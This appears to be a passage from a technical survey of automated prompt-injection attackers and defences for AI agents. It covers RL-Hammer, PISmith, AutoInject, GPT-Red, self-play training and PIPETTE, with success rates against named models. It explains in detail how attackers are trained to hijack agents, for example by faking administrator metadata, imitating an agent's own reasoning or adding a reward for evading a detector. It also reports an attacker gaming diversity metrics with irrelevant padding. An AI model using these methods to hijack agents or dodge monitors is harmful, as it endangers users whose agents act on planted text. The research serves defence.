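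RL-Hammer also drops the penalty in standard GRPO that keeps a model close to its original behaviour. That penalty is useful for a chatbot but holds back a specialist attacker. An attack earns a reward only if the attacker encloses it in special markers, because without this rule its prompts sometimes grew endlessly. When using the markers earned a separate reward, the attacker perfected the format and neglected the attack.

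The attacker was itself a copy of Llama 3.1 8B. It trained on 310 InjecAgent cases, with eight attempts per case and 40 passes through the data, for a total of about 99,000 attempts, each tried on two targets. Training ran on a single node of Nvidia H200 chips, but Wen and colleagues consider the number of queries a serious limitation, partly because a model's provider might notice them and ban the account.

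The table shows how often four of the trained attackers succeeded on 100 new InjecAgent cases. Each row is a separate attacker.

| Robust target in training | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 1% | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-5, with GPT-5-mini | 63% | 72% | 18% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 92% | 10% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 26% | 0% | 24% | 77% |

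Each attacker did well against the model it was trained against, but transfer to other models was uneven. No attacker trained against another company's models scored above 1% on GPT-5. An attacker trained against GPT-5-mini but not GPT-5 scored 0% on GPT-5.

InjecAgent also makes attacks easier by giving the agent only two tools, one for the user's task and one for the attacker's. On AgentDojo, where the agent has every tool in its environment, RL-Hammer succeeded 51% of the time against GPT-4o and 26% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These rates understate the attack's strength, because the agents completed only 63% and 40% of the attacker's instructions even when Wen and colleagues presented those instructions as ordinary user requests.

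RL-Hammer tends to settle on one template and reuse it for every goal. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a typical case, in which a user asks an agent to open a recipe page that contains a request for a payment. The request alone failed against Llama 3.1 8B. After 20 passes of training, the attacker had learned to add assurances that all necessary permissions were in place, and the agent paid. In this single case, the same training didn't break a version of Llama hardened with the paper's own method.

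RL-Hammer's attacks read like normal prose, so a filter for improbable text caught none of them, though it caught 85% of GCG's. A language model used as a detector caught 85% of RL-Hammer's attacks. Wen and colleagues then added a reward for evading that detector, and its detection rate fell to zero while the attacks still worked 97% of the time.

### Learning more from rare successes

*PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) kept a single target and changed how the attacker learns from it. It identified two problems with plain GRPO when successes are rare. The attacker copies the wording of its first few successes, and soon its attempts are so similar that it stops finding better ones. Even when the attempts stay varied, the many failures dilute the learning signal from the rare successes.

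To keep the attempts varied, PISmith adds a bonus for entropy, which measures how widely the attacker spreads its bets when it chooses each next token. The bonus grows as the success rate falls, but it stops once entropy reaches a cap, because otherwise the attacks would turn into gibberish. PISmith also multiplies the advantage of each success by

$$\gamma = 1 + (\gamma_{\max}-1)\,\frac{\tau-\bar r}{\tau}$$

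whenever the average reward $\bar r$ is below the threshold $\tau$. The default settings are $\gamma_{\max}=5$ and $\tau=0.5$. In the group of four above, $\bar r$ is 0.25 and the multiplier is 3, so the advantage of the successful message rises from 1.73 to 5.20 while the failures stay at −0.58.

The main test targeted Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model hardened against injections, on 13 sets of text tasks such as answering questions about a document. The attacker, Qwen3-4B, was trained on only 100 examples from one of the 13 sets. On average, a single attempt by the full PISmith system succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 48% for RL-Hammer and 5% for plain GRPO. PISmith reached 9% without the entropy bonus and 57% without the multiplier, so keeping the attempts varied seems to matter most.

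In these tests, people supplied part of the winning strategy by instructing the attacker to present the injected task as a new and necessary step in the user's task. RL-Hammer and plain GRPO received the same instructions, so the comparison between the three is fair, but the 87% doesn't show that PISmith can discover such a strategy alone.

PISmith needed 15,000 training queries, half as many as RL-Hammer in the same setup. Yin, Geng and colleagues calculate that PISmith used 32,000 queries in total, including training, compared with 82,000 for TAP. They attacked 1,700 cases, using about 48 queries per case with TAP and 10 with PISmith. By their figures, PISmith uses fewer queries overall only when there are more than about 390 cases to attack. A developer with 50 scenarios would use fewer queries with TAP, although TAP succeeded only 11% of the time in these tests.

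PISmith also worked against agents, and its first attempts on InjecAgent succeeded at least 95% of the time, even against GPT-5-nano. On AgentDojo, the rate was 62% against GPT-4o-mini and 24% against GPT-5-nano. Those attackers had trained only on AgentDojo's office tasks. Adding more varied training tasks from another benchmark, AgentDyn, raised the rate against GPT-5-nano to 52%, so the target's apparent robustness was partly due to the attacker's narrow training.

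### Ranking the failures

PISmith's multiplier has no effect if every attempt fails. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) address this by giving different failures different rewards. A second model compares each new attempt by their attacker, AutoInject, with the best one so far and estimates the probability that the new one is more likely to work. The program adds this probability to the reward.

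Suppose all four calendar messages fail, but the comparison model scores them 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. If they are otherwise equal, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, so the attacker can still learn from the differences. The comparison model's scores could be wrong, however, so AutoInject lowers their weight from 0.8 to 0.1 as it uses up its queries, to make real successes count for more later.

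Chen and colleagues tested how much each part helps on AgentDojo's banking tasks:

| Version | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Full AutoInject | 97.7% | 36.6% |
| No comparison score | 95.1% | 25.0% |
| No weight updates | 88.3% | 19.4% |
| Neither | 90.5% | 17.4% |

Generating many attempts and keeping the best was nearly enough against the easier target, but training roughly doubled the success rate against the harder one.

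AutoInject trains a new attacker for every pairing of user task and attacker goal. Like those of PAIR and TAP, its success rates therefore come from the same scenarios it used to develop its attacks. Each attacker uses at most 260 queries and takes about an hour and a half to train on one Titan RTX graphics card. A run over all 949 AgentDojo pairings could take up to 247,000 queries.

On the full benchmark, AutoInject broke 58% of the pairings with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 48% with GPT-4.1-nano and 11% with GPT-5-nano. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, it broke seven of the 32 hardest pairings (22%), while the best fixed template broke one. RL-Hammer's 99% success rate against the same model was measured on InjecAgent, a much easier test.

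AutoInject does about as well as search methods against the small open model Qwen3-4B. It reached 42.5%, while Chen and colleagues report 36.6% for TAP, and Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr got 45% from TAP on the same set of pairings when GPT-5 wrote the attacks. AutoInject's result is still impressive because its attacker has only 1.5 billion parameters and writes at most 30 tokens, which it adds to a fixed template. An evolutionary search with the same 1.5-billion-parameter model and the same query limit did about as well on Qwen3-4B, but reached only 13.9% on banking tasks against GPT-5-nano, compared with AutoInject's 36.6%.

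Chen and colleagues also reused attacks developed against GPT-5-nano on eight other pairings and on other models. These attacks succeeded 56% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 48% on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 0% and 25% for RL-Hammer's attacks. RL-Hammer did better on GPT-5-nano itself, where it succeeded 25% of the time and Chen and colleagues' attacks succeeded 10%. Eight pairings are too few for firm conclusions. On Gemini, the agent also completed the user's own task in only 7% of runs, so a user would probably have noticed that something was wrong.

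### A series of harder targets

OpenAI trained the GPT-5.6 models partly against GPT-Red, its own automated attacker. Yin, Jin and colleagues tried PISmith and RL-Hammer on two of these models, GPT-5.6-Luna and the more robust GPT-5.6-Terra, and neither attacker found a working injection. The researchers kept PISmith's training algorithm but used a curriculum, training the attacker against a series of increasingly robust targets. The attacker, again Qwen3-4B, started each stage with the weights from the previous one.

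The tests used AgentDyn, which has 560 cases from shopping, GitHub and daily life. Each cell below shows the success rate of single attempts (ASR@1), followed by the share of cases broken at least once in ten attempts (ASR@10).

| Targets in training | Tested on Luna | Tested on Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model under test | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Luna | 0.4% / 1.4% | – |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna | 66.3% / 87.5% | – |
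| GPT-5-nano, Terra | – | 0.9% / 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | 69.6% / 93.8% | 18.3% / 45.0% |

Whether the attacker could be trained against Terra depended almost entirely on the choice of intermediate target. The attacker trained on GPT-5-nano failed in all 1,800 attempts against Terra, so moving straight to Terra was nearly useless. After the stage on Luna, 1.9% of its attempts against Terra succeeded. That rate is low for an attack, but it produced enough groups with both successes and failures for training to continue. Yin and colleagues recommend freezing the attacker before each stage and checking whether it ever beats the next target.

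The attacks also changed from stage to stage. If the goal were the lunch appointment, the attacker trained on GPT-4o-mini would tell the agent to forget the summary and add the appointment, an open conflict of the kind that newer models learn to reject. The attacker trained on GPT-5-nano would keep the summary but insist, with warnings, that the appointment had to come first. After training on Luna and Terra, it would drop the warnings and restate the user's request as a list of steps, with the appointment at the top. This last strategy closely resembles the most useful one in PIMiner's library, although nothing in the attacker's instructions suggested it.

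The overall figures include the GitHub cases, which were the only ones the attacker trained on. On Terra, it succeeded within ten attempts on 58% of the GitHub cases, 45% of the daily-life cases and 32% of the shopping cases. It also succeeded on 30% of the AgentDojo cases, none of which it had trained on.

Yin and colleagues' attacker transferred surprisingly well to other models, given that Wang and colleagues list poor transfer as a general weakness of attackers trained this way. With no further training, it broke 95% of AgentDyn cases within ten attempts on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 47% on GPT-6-Luna, 36% on Muse Spark 1.2 and 22% on Gemini 3.6 Flash. Further training against Muse Spark 1.2 raised its success rate on that model to 82%, and the improved attacker also broke 74% of cases on version 1.3, which it had not been trained against. It broke only 7% on GPT-5.6-Sol, the most robust model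 in its family, which Yin and colleagues couldn't afford to train against. None of the targets was a Claude model, and RL-Hammer's GPT-5 attacker had done badly on Claude models.

They don't report how many queries training took in total. With PISmith's default settings, the 180 GitHub cases would take 27,000 queries per stage, or 81,000 for all three stages.

Training on two targets at once could still work, despite RL-Hammer's result of zero in this experiment. The easy target here was Llama 3.1 8B, which is far weaker than GPT-5.6. In the original work, Wen and colleagues trained against GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini together, which are closer in strength, and a pair like that might have done better here too.

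### Rewarding variety

The attackers that Perez and colleagues trained in 2022 already tended to settle on one formula. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, attributes their narrow range of test cases to a lack of incentive to explore. If an attacker earns the same reward for repeating a trick as for finding it, training does not push it to find new ones.

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, added a reward for novelty, an idea borrowed from curiosity-driven exploration, which rewards a learning agent for finding unfamiliar situations. Their attackers covered a wider range of test cases than earlier methods and were at least as effective. But *DiveR-CT* (2024), which presents another attacker, reports that rewards for differing in meaning from past attempts encourage variety at first and then lose their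 effect as training continues.

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming* (2024), by Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI, separates generating attack goals from training the attacker to achieve them. A language model first generates a wide range of goals, each with its own criteria for success. A harmless example is getting a chatbot to persuade its user to exercise every day. The attacker then trains on these goals and is rewarded according to each goal's criteria. The goals are generated separately because the attacker could otherwise keep returning to the easiest one. To vary its methods as well, the attacker makes several attempts in sequence and receives a higher reward for attempts that differ from its earlier ones.

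All of this depends on measuring difference correctly, but Wen and colleagues found that RL-Hammer could improve its scores on the measures without changing its strategy. They tried rewards based on four measures: BLEU, which compares wording; two that compare numerical representations of meaning; and a language model's judgement of similarity. Training with any one of them improved the attacker's score on that measure, and the attacks still worked at least 98% of the time.

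When they read the attacks, they found that the attacker had lowered its BLEU score by varying capital letters and swapping in other words. To change the overall meaning, it had put an irrelevant question, such as one about the sleeping habits of ancient peoples, before the same instruction. In that version, the language model's similarity score fell from 0.96 to 0.01, so this score also failed to distinguish padding from a new strategy.

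PISmith's entropy bonus has a similar weakness because it rewards variety in token choice, and He and colleagues found that PISmith still reuses a few strategies. Training several attackers with different random seeds may be a simpler remedy. Wen and colleagues noticed that such runs often settled on different strategies, but each extra attacker requires another full training run.

### OpenAI's attacker for Atlas

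The attacker that OpenAI described in December 2025 combines PAIR-style revision with reinforcement learning. It targets the agent in the ChatGPT Atlas browser, which can read pages, click and type on a user's behalf. While still reasoning about a scenario, the attacker can test a draft injection in the simulator described earlier and revise it several times based on the agent's reasoning and actions before choosing a final version. Reinforcement learning then updates the attacker's weights based on the results.

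In the lunch scenario, the trace might show that the agent considered adding the appointment but decided that the sender had no authority to ask. The attacker could then address that objection in its next draft. Revising drafts probably also eases the sparse-reward problem, since the attacker should succeed more often, and more of its groups will then contain both successes and failures.

In an example from OpenAI, the attacker plants an email telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asks for an out-of-office reply, the agent finds the email while working on the task, treats it as an instruction, and resigns on the user's behalf instead of writing the reply.

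The only figure OpenAI gives for the attacker's abilities is the length of the harmful tasks it can steer the agent through, "tens (or even hundreds) of steps". OpenAI says the attacker found strategies that its human testers and outside reports had not, but doesn't say how many. It gives no success rate, query count or amount of compute, so readers can't compare this attacker with RL-Hammer or PISmith. OpenAI also says it trained a new version of the browser agent on the discovered attacks and released it to all Atlas users, but it doesn't report how often the attacks worked before and after this training.

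## Training attacker and defender against each other

An attacker that trains against a fixed target can be left with little to learn from once it finds a reliable trick. Suppose it finds one that adds the lunch appointment 99% of the time. If it makes 15 attempts per group, only 14% of its groups will contain both a success and a failure. In the other groups every message gets an advantage of zero, so the attacker has no incentive to look for a second trick, even though a developer would need to know both to repair the target.

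In co-training, the target (usually called the defender) learns as well. As it learns to ignore the first trick, the attacker's success rate falls, perhaps to 60%, and almost every group again contains both successes and failures. The attacker then earns rewards for whatever still works. The defender benefits because it keeps training on attacks aimed at its current weaknesses. But if the defender gets too far ahead, every attack fails and the attacker again learns nothing.

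In *SEAS*, Diao, Li and colleagues (2024) trained an attacker and a target, both built on Llama 3 8B, over three rounds. In each round, the attacker wrote five prompts from each of 5,000 seeds, the target gave five responses to each prompt, and a safety classifier labelled all 125,000 responses. The team then trained both models on pairs of texts, teaching the attacker to prefer prompts that had worked over ones that had failed, and the target to prefer safe responses over unsafe ones. Training in rounds helped, as the final target gave unsafe responses to 7.0% of the team's test prompts, compared with 26.8% for a target trained on the data from all three rounds at once.

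### One model in both roles

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) describes Self-RedTeam, which updates both attacker and defender continuously. A single model plays both roles under different instructions. In each role, it reasons privately before writing the text that the other role sees.

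Suppose again that a developer has forbidden limericks. The program gives the attacker either a forbidden request, such as writing a limerick, or an innocent one, such as explaining where limericks come from. The attacker disguises the forbidden request, or rewrites the innocent one so that it looks suspicious. The defender loses if it writes the limerick or refuses the innocent request. Without the innocent requests, it could win every game by refusing everything.

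In the simplified game that Liu and colleagues analyse, the attacker's policy $\pi_A$ produces a prompt $y_A$, the defender's policy $\pi_D$ produces a response $y_D$, and a reward model scores the pair:

$$\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D}\ \mathbb{E}\left[r(y_A,y_D)\right]$$

An unsafe response scores −1 and a safe one scores between 0 and 1. The defender tries to raise the average score and the attacker tries to lower it. The game is at a Nash equilibrium when neither side could do better by changing its policy alone. Liu and colleagues prove that at such an equilibrium the defender responds safely to every possible prompt.

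To prove this, suppose one prompt still drew an unsafe response at equilibrium. The attacker could push the defender's average score to −1 by sending that prompt every time, so the average must already be −1. But the defender could then raise its score to at least 0 by refusing everything, which contradicts the equilibrium.

This guarantee depends on reaching an exact equilibrium, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge is hard in practice. They use the theorem mainly to motivate training both sides. The proof also assumes that a refusal never scores below zero and that the attacker can choose any prompt, while a real attacker finds only some of them. "Safe" means that the reward model rates the response as safe, so an unsafe response that it wrongly rates as safe still satisfies the theorem. A defender that refuses everything also satisfies it when refusal is the highest-scoring option. The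 actual training adds rewards for following the required format and for keeping the intent of the original request, which the proof does not cover.

The team tested the method on five models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows results from August 2025 for Llama 3.1 8B. The last column is the model's win rate against GPT-4o on ordinary instructions.

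| Training | Complied with disguised harmful requests | Complied with innocent requests that looked harmful | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 67.5% | 98.4% | 24.7% |
| Defender only, fixed attacks | 35.2% | 95.2% | 18.5% |
| Self-play | 14.4% | 83.2% | 16.9% |
| Self-play without private reasoning | 0.9% | 45.2% | 23.7% |
| Defender only, plus ordinary examples | 26.3% | 93.2% | 22.5% |
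| Self-play, plus ordinary examples | 19.2% | 90.8% | 20.6% |

Training with self-play made the model more resistant than training on fixed attacks did, but some of the gain came from refusing more often. The version without private reasoning almost never complied with harmful requests, but it also refused more than half of the innocent ones. The last two rows are the fairest comparison because both versions also trained on ordinary conversations to preserve their usefulness. In those rows, self-play lowered compliance with harmful requests by seven points and with innocent ones by about two.

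The headline reduction in attack success, up to 95%, is the largest on any of the benchmarks. Self-play lowered the success rate of attacks spread over several messages, which the models hadn't trained on, from 76% to 42% on Llama 3.1 8B but only from 88% to 80% on Qwen 2.5 7B. That test used 50 harmful requests.

Co-training also kept the attacker's prompts more varied. An attacker trained against a fixed defender drifted towards a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns, whatever request it started from. By the end, only about half of its rewrites kept the original intent. The co-trained attacker's prompts were 17.8% more diverse by a measure that compares the meanings of whole prompts. RL-Hammer learned to inflate a similar measure by adding irrelevant text, but Self-RedTeam doesn't reward its attacker for diversity, so training didn't encourage this kind of padding.

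Using the same weights for the attacker and defender saves computing power, but the defender's training also affects the attacker, which sometimes refused to write harmful prompts. Liu and colleagues regard this as a useful safeguard against misuse, but it makes the attacker worse at red-teaming.

### GPT-Red and its many defenders

OpenAI uses separate models and much more computing power. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe an attacker that started from the weights of GPT-5.5. Its training took about as much compute as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models, which makes it the largest safety training run that anyone has documented. One training step works as follows:

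1. A program picks a task, a defender, a goal for the attacker and the place where the attacker's text will go.
2. GPT-Red usually sees the user's latest message and the original content of that place. It writes a draft and tries it on the defender. It may get back the defender's whole run, the probabilities the defender gave to each token, and comments from judges. It can then revise the draft, within a limit on queries.
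3. It submits one final attack. Programs and judge models check that the attack obeys the rules, and one that breaks them earns nothing.
4. The defender meets the final attack partway through its task and carries on from there. The earlier trials don't count.
5. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

Wallace and colleagues call this black-box access, but by this report's definitions it is at least grey-box. It includes token probabilities, which most outside attackers would not get.

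The tasks come from OpenAI's ordinary training environments for agents, so the attacker trains in a wide range of settings, each with its own limits and rewards.

| Setting | What GPT-Red may change | What earns GPT-Red a reward | What earns the defender a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect injection in text | One tool result, such as a web page, email or calendar entry, or a few unprivileged files | The agent carries out the attacker's goal | Ignoring the attack and finishing the user's task |
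| Indirect injection in images | One image, or a marked region of a page such as a banner advertisement | The same | The same |
| Direct injection | One message from a user or developer | The model breaks an instruction of higher priority | Keeping to that instruction |
| Jailbreak | The user's side of a conversation | A response close to the most harmful one possible | A refusal or a safe response |

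In a direct injection, the user tries to override instructions that rank above their own. For example, the developer might forbid the word "limerick" and the attacker try to get the chatbot to use it. A program can check exactly whether the word appears in the chatbot's reply. In these settings, one side's gain is often the other's loss.

The rewards for indirect injection are less symmetrical. An email agent that abandons its summary when it sees the stranger's message blocks GPT-Red's attack but earns no reward. This should discourage the overcaution that He and colleagues warn about.

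Several rules stop GPT-Red from winning too easily. It can't edit privileged files, such as the user's standing instructions to a coding agent. If it replaces an image, the new one must keep the facts the user needs. For jailbreaks, a filter rejects prompts that already contain the forbidden material and only ask for a translation, because the response would give the user no new information.

In the team's early experiments, an attacker co-trained with a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Adding more defenders, each resistant to different attacks, encouraged the attacker to probe the one it was facing for its particular weakness. In one test, the team trained an early attacker against nine frozen defenders, then replayed the attacks it had found for each defender on the other eight. The attacks often didn't transfer, so the attacker had apparently tailored them. Since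 those nine defenders weren't learning, a varied population seems to help even without co-training.

Co-training also benefits the attacker. Attackers that trained alone got better at beating their own target but did worse against unfamiliar ones, and they were more likely to end up relying on one strategy. During self-play, the attacker's success rate dropped whenever the defender learned to resist its current approach, and recovered when it found another. Later versions of the attacker did better against nearly every version of the defender, old or new, so the attacker generally kept its old skills as it learned new ones.

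The attacks grew more elaborate over the run, from openly telling the model to disregard its instructions to imitating its private reasoning. In the lunch scenario, the stranger's email would include text that reads like the agent's own notes and concludes that the appointment is necessary. The agent may then mistake the attacker's request for a decision it has already made. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that the direct form of this attack succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol.

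### What GPT-Red could break

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on a copy of the scenarios from the competition behind IPI Arena. GPT-Red had not trained on any of them. Against GPT-5.1, it succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human red-teamers.

The comparison favours GPT-Red because it could test and revise each attack before submitting it. Wallace and colleagues also describe these figures as average success rates, and an average over human attempts would include people's early experiments. An untrained GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it had to write a single attack without testing it, and much better once it could query the target. PIMiner, whose weights never change, broke 62% of its own IPI Arena test scenarios on GPT-5.1 within ten attempts. So the ability to revise probably explains a good part of the gap, and training adds to it. Wallace and colleagues caution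 in a footnote that people may still find scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't consider.

Two further tests used complete agents. The first targeted Vendy, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, takes orders over Slack and sets its own prices. GPT-Red had a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. It then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, getting the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and sell it for 50 cents, and cancelling another customer's order. It used false metadata to make its message appear to come from a trusted administrator. This is good evidence that an attack can carry over from a simulation to a deployed agent, although the test covered only one system and the simulation closely resembled it.

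In the second test, GPT-Red tried to steal data from a coding agent, Codex, running on GPT-5.4 mini. The attacker could choose which of ten scenarios to try next and apply lessons from one to another. GPT-Red and an untrained GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red went on to break harder ones.

### Resistance to a familiar attacker

After training GPT-Red, OpenAI used it to write attacks for the training of GPT-5.6. The most robust version, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. OpenAI also says that this training did not affect the model's ordinary capabilities or make it more likely to refuse legitimate requests.

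That failure rate measures resistance to an attacker the model has already trained against. Training lowers the success of the kinds of attacks that attacker tends to write, and testing with the same attacker mostly produces more of them. An attacker that writes different kinds of attacks may find weaknesses that never came up in training. The SEAS results below show how large the difference can be. Its final target models had trained on attacks from the first three attackers, but not on attacks from the last.

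| Attacker | Success on final Llama target | Success on final Qwen target |
|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| After round 1 | 7.1% | 0.8% |
| After round 2 | 24.9% | 1.3% |
| After round 3 | 74.0% | 1.1% |

The Llama target had looked safer than GPT-4 on the team's fixed test set, yet the newest attacker broke it three times out of four. When Diao and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen 2.5 3B, the gap disappeared. The Qwen target could have learned a more general defence, but its attacker had also barely improved. The third-round attacker broke the original Qwen target 57% of the time, compared with 56% for the second-round attacker. A low success rate is therefore weak evidence that a target is safe without some sign that the attacker is strong. Both experiments used small models from 2024.

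Wallace and colleagues also ran harder tests of GPT-5.6. They trained it on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's indirect injections and kept the stronger half for testing. They held back one dataset from each type of task and left out coding agents entirely. On these tests, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. These results are a better guide than the 0.05% to how GPT-5.6 handles new situations, but unfamiliarity isn't the only reason for the difference. The attacks were indirect injections, and the team had deliberately chosen strong ones. The scoring also contains some errors, so even a perfect model might not reach 100%.

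GPT-5.6 did much better in two other tests of indirect injection. In the IPI Arena scenarios, GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of its attempts, even though it could revise its attacks. In the other test, which used human attacks from the competition, none counted as successful after the team corrected one grading error. This test was easier because the attacks were fixed texts written for older models.

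Attackers from outside the joint training give a more independent check of the defender, but the result depends on which attacker the tester picks. GPT-5.6-Terra withstood every attack from PISmith and RL-Hammer, yet Yin, Jin and colleagues' attacker broke it in almost half of the test cases within ten attempts.

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe how Google continuously runs a collection of automated, adaptive attacks against successive versions of Gemini and uses the results to make the model more resistant. Because the attacks adapt to each new version, testing isn't limited to attacks that worked on the previous one.

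### Do more attacks make a better defence?

He et al. tested whether an attacker that finds more successful attacks provides better training data. They had RL-Hammer and PISmith attack the same models on 560 AgentDyn cases, then trained each model on the attacks that had worked. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69% of the cases and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282.

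They tested the trained agents on 40 AgentDojo cases, using three attacks the agents hadn't seen: a fixed method that imitates the formatting of a conversation, TAP, and a genetic search. The table shows the success rate of whichever of these did best, with PIPETTE's own attacker in the last column. In supervised training, the agent copied the actions it would have taken without an attack. In reinforcement learning, it earned a reward for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's.

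| Model and defence training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's larger collection produced a weaker defence in three of the four setups, but with only 40 cases, each case is worth 2.5 percentage points. The largest gap, between 27.5% and 47.5%, is eight cases. The other three are one or two cases each, and one of those favours the larger collection. The two Llama collections were also nearly the same size (1,671 and 1,783 attacks), so comparing them tells us little about the effect of size. The experiment shows that a larger collection doesn't guarantee a better defence, but it is much weaker evidence that larger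 collections tend to produce worse ones.

Another problem with the supervised results for Llama is that the trained agent completed far fewer tasks, which in itself makes an agent harder to hijack. After training on either attacker's collection, it completed only about 16% of ordinary tasks with no attack present, down from 40%.

He and colleagues suspect that PISmith applied the same few strategies to more cases. Thousands of reworded copies of one trick may teach a defender to resist that trick and little else. They designed PIPETTE's attacker to look for new strategies, and it measures novelty in four steps:

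1. A small language model reads each successful attack and describes how it diverts the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers.
2. A program converts the descriptions into embeddings and finds 32 recurring components that can be combined to reproduce them. These form a dictionary of strategies. One entry might be pretending that the user's task is already finished.
3. For each new attack, the program finds the entries that best match its description. Another model rates how fully they explain the attack, on a scale that runs from 0 to 1 after conversion.
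4. Every 25 training steps, the program rebuilds the dictionary. It keeps the old descriptions and adds those of attacks that the dictionary explained poorly.

If $\Phi$ is 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failure, and $\text{ES}$ is the rating from step 3, the extra reward is

$$r_{\text{cov}} = \Phi\,(1-\text{ES}).$$

Suppose four messages all add the lunch appointment, and their ratings are 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.25. The ordinary reward is 1 for each, so the attacker learns nothing from it. The extra rewards are 0, 0, 0.25 and 0.75, which give advantages of −0.82, −0.82, 0 and +1.63. The attacker learns to write more messages like the fourth. A new idea that fails gets no reward, so the attacker can't get the extra reward by writing strange but useless text.

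PIPETTE solves the fixed-target problem differently from self-play. Its target stays frozen while the attacker trains, but the attacker gets less reward for a trick once that trick is in the dictionary.

PIPETTE's collections led to the lowest attack success rates in all four setups. They were also the largest, with 8,299 attacks for Qwen and 2,112 for Llama, so the comparison can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. He and colleagues found support for variety as an explanation when they measured how well each attacker's dictionary explained the fixed attack method from the evaluation. For Qwen, RL-Hammer's dictionary levelled off at about 0.20, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. But a language model assigns these ratings, and nobody has checked them against human judgement. He and colleagues don't claim to have shown that narrow coverage is the only cause of the weaker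 defences.

The complete system also changes how the defender trains. Before each action, the defender checks whether the latest tool result contains instructions, and whether its planned tool calls serve the user's request. Training also adds a reward for each token. The program compares how likely the defender would be to write the token if told to ignore the planted text and if told to obey it, then favours tokens that are more likely in the first case. These rewards show where the defender went wrong, which a single score for the whole run can't do.

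This training cut the genetic search's success rate on Qwen3.6-27B from 70% to 5%. With SecOPD, an earlier defence, the rate was 30%. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the training cut the rate from 92.5% to 10%. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. Under attack, Qwen3.6-27B finished the user's task in 90% of cases, down from 97.5%.

These results come from the same 40 cases, which He and colleagues chose because simple attacks on them already worked against an undefended Qwen3-4B. The cases are therefore a useful stress test, but success rates on them don't show how often attacks succeed in general. The searches used a 4-billion-parameter attacker and stopped after about 250 attempts per case, so a stronger attacker might do better.

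PIPETTE makes only one pass, collecting attacks and then training the defender, so it can't find weaknesses that this training introduces. The paper leaves further rounds to future work and notes that the hardened agent may resist so many attacks that a new attacker would have too few successes to learn from.

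## Searching over text planted in web pages, tool outputs and skills

In most of the injection tests described so far, the benchmark fixed where the attacker's text would go. An attack on AgentDojo, for example, is a function that takes a goal and returns text for placeholders that Debenedetti and colleagues defined in advance. Someone who attacks an agent through an email, a product review or a forum comment also has to choose where to put the text, and other people write most of what the agent reads.

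Planted text can only work if the agent opens the page that holds it. The text must also suit both the user's task and the attacker's goal, as Wang and colleagues argued when they designed PIMiner. Testing is slow because each attempt requires a full agent run, so Damianakis and Psounis limit their attempts per scenario. The methods below differ in what they vary (the wording, its placement or a whole software package) and in how much of the agent's run they observe.

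### Mutating templates: AgentVigil

*AgentVigil* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the location of the planted text fixed and searches over its wording. It adapts fuzzing, a software-testing technique that feeds a program many altered inputs and keeps the ones that cause trouble. Its inputs are templates with slots for details such as the user's task and the attacker's goal, so one template can be used in many scenarios. The attacker sees only whether each attempt succeeded.

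The search starts from a collection of known templates, and each iteration works as follows:

1. The program selects a promising template.
2. GPT-4o-mini alters it in one of five randomly chosen ways: shortening it, expanding it, rephrasing it, writing something similar, or combining it with another template.
3. The program tries the new template on a sample of scenarios. The score is the share of scenarios it breaks, plus a bonus for any that earlier templates had failed to break.

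For the first step, the program keeps a tree that records which template came from which. It selects templates by a rule called UCB1, which in its usual form picks the template $i$ with the highest value of

$$\bar{s}_i + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i}}.$$

Here $\bar{s}_i$ is the template's score, $n_i$ is the number of times the program has visited it, $N$ is the total number of visits and $c$ sets the weight given to exploration. Suppose one template scores 0.5 after ten visits and an unrelated one scores 0.4 after two. With $c=1$, the formula gives 1.00 for the first and 1.51 for the second, so the program mutates the second despite its lower score. Each visit to a template also counts as a visit to its ancestors, so a family that the search has already explored heavily gets a smaller exploration bonus.

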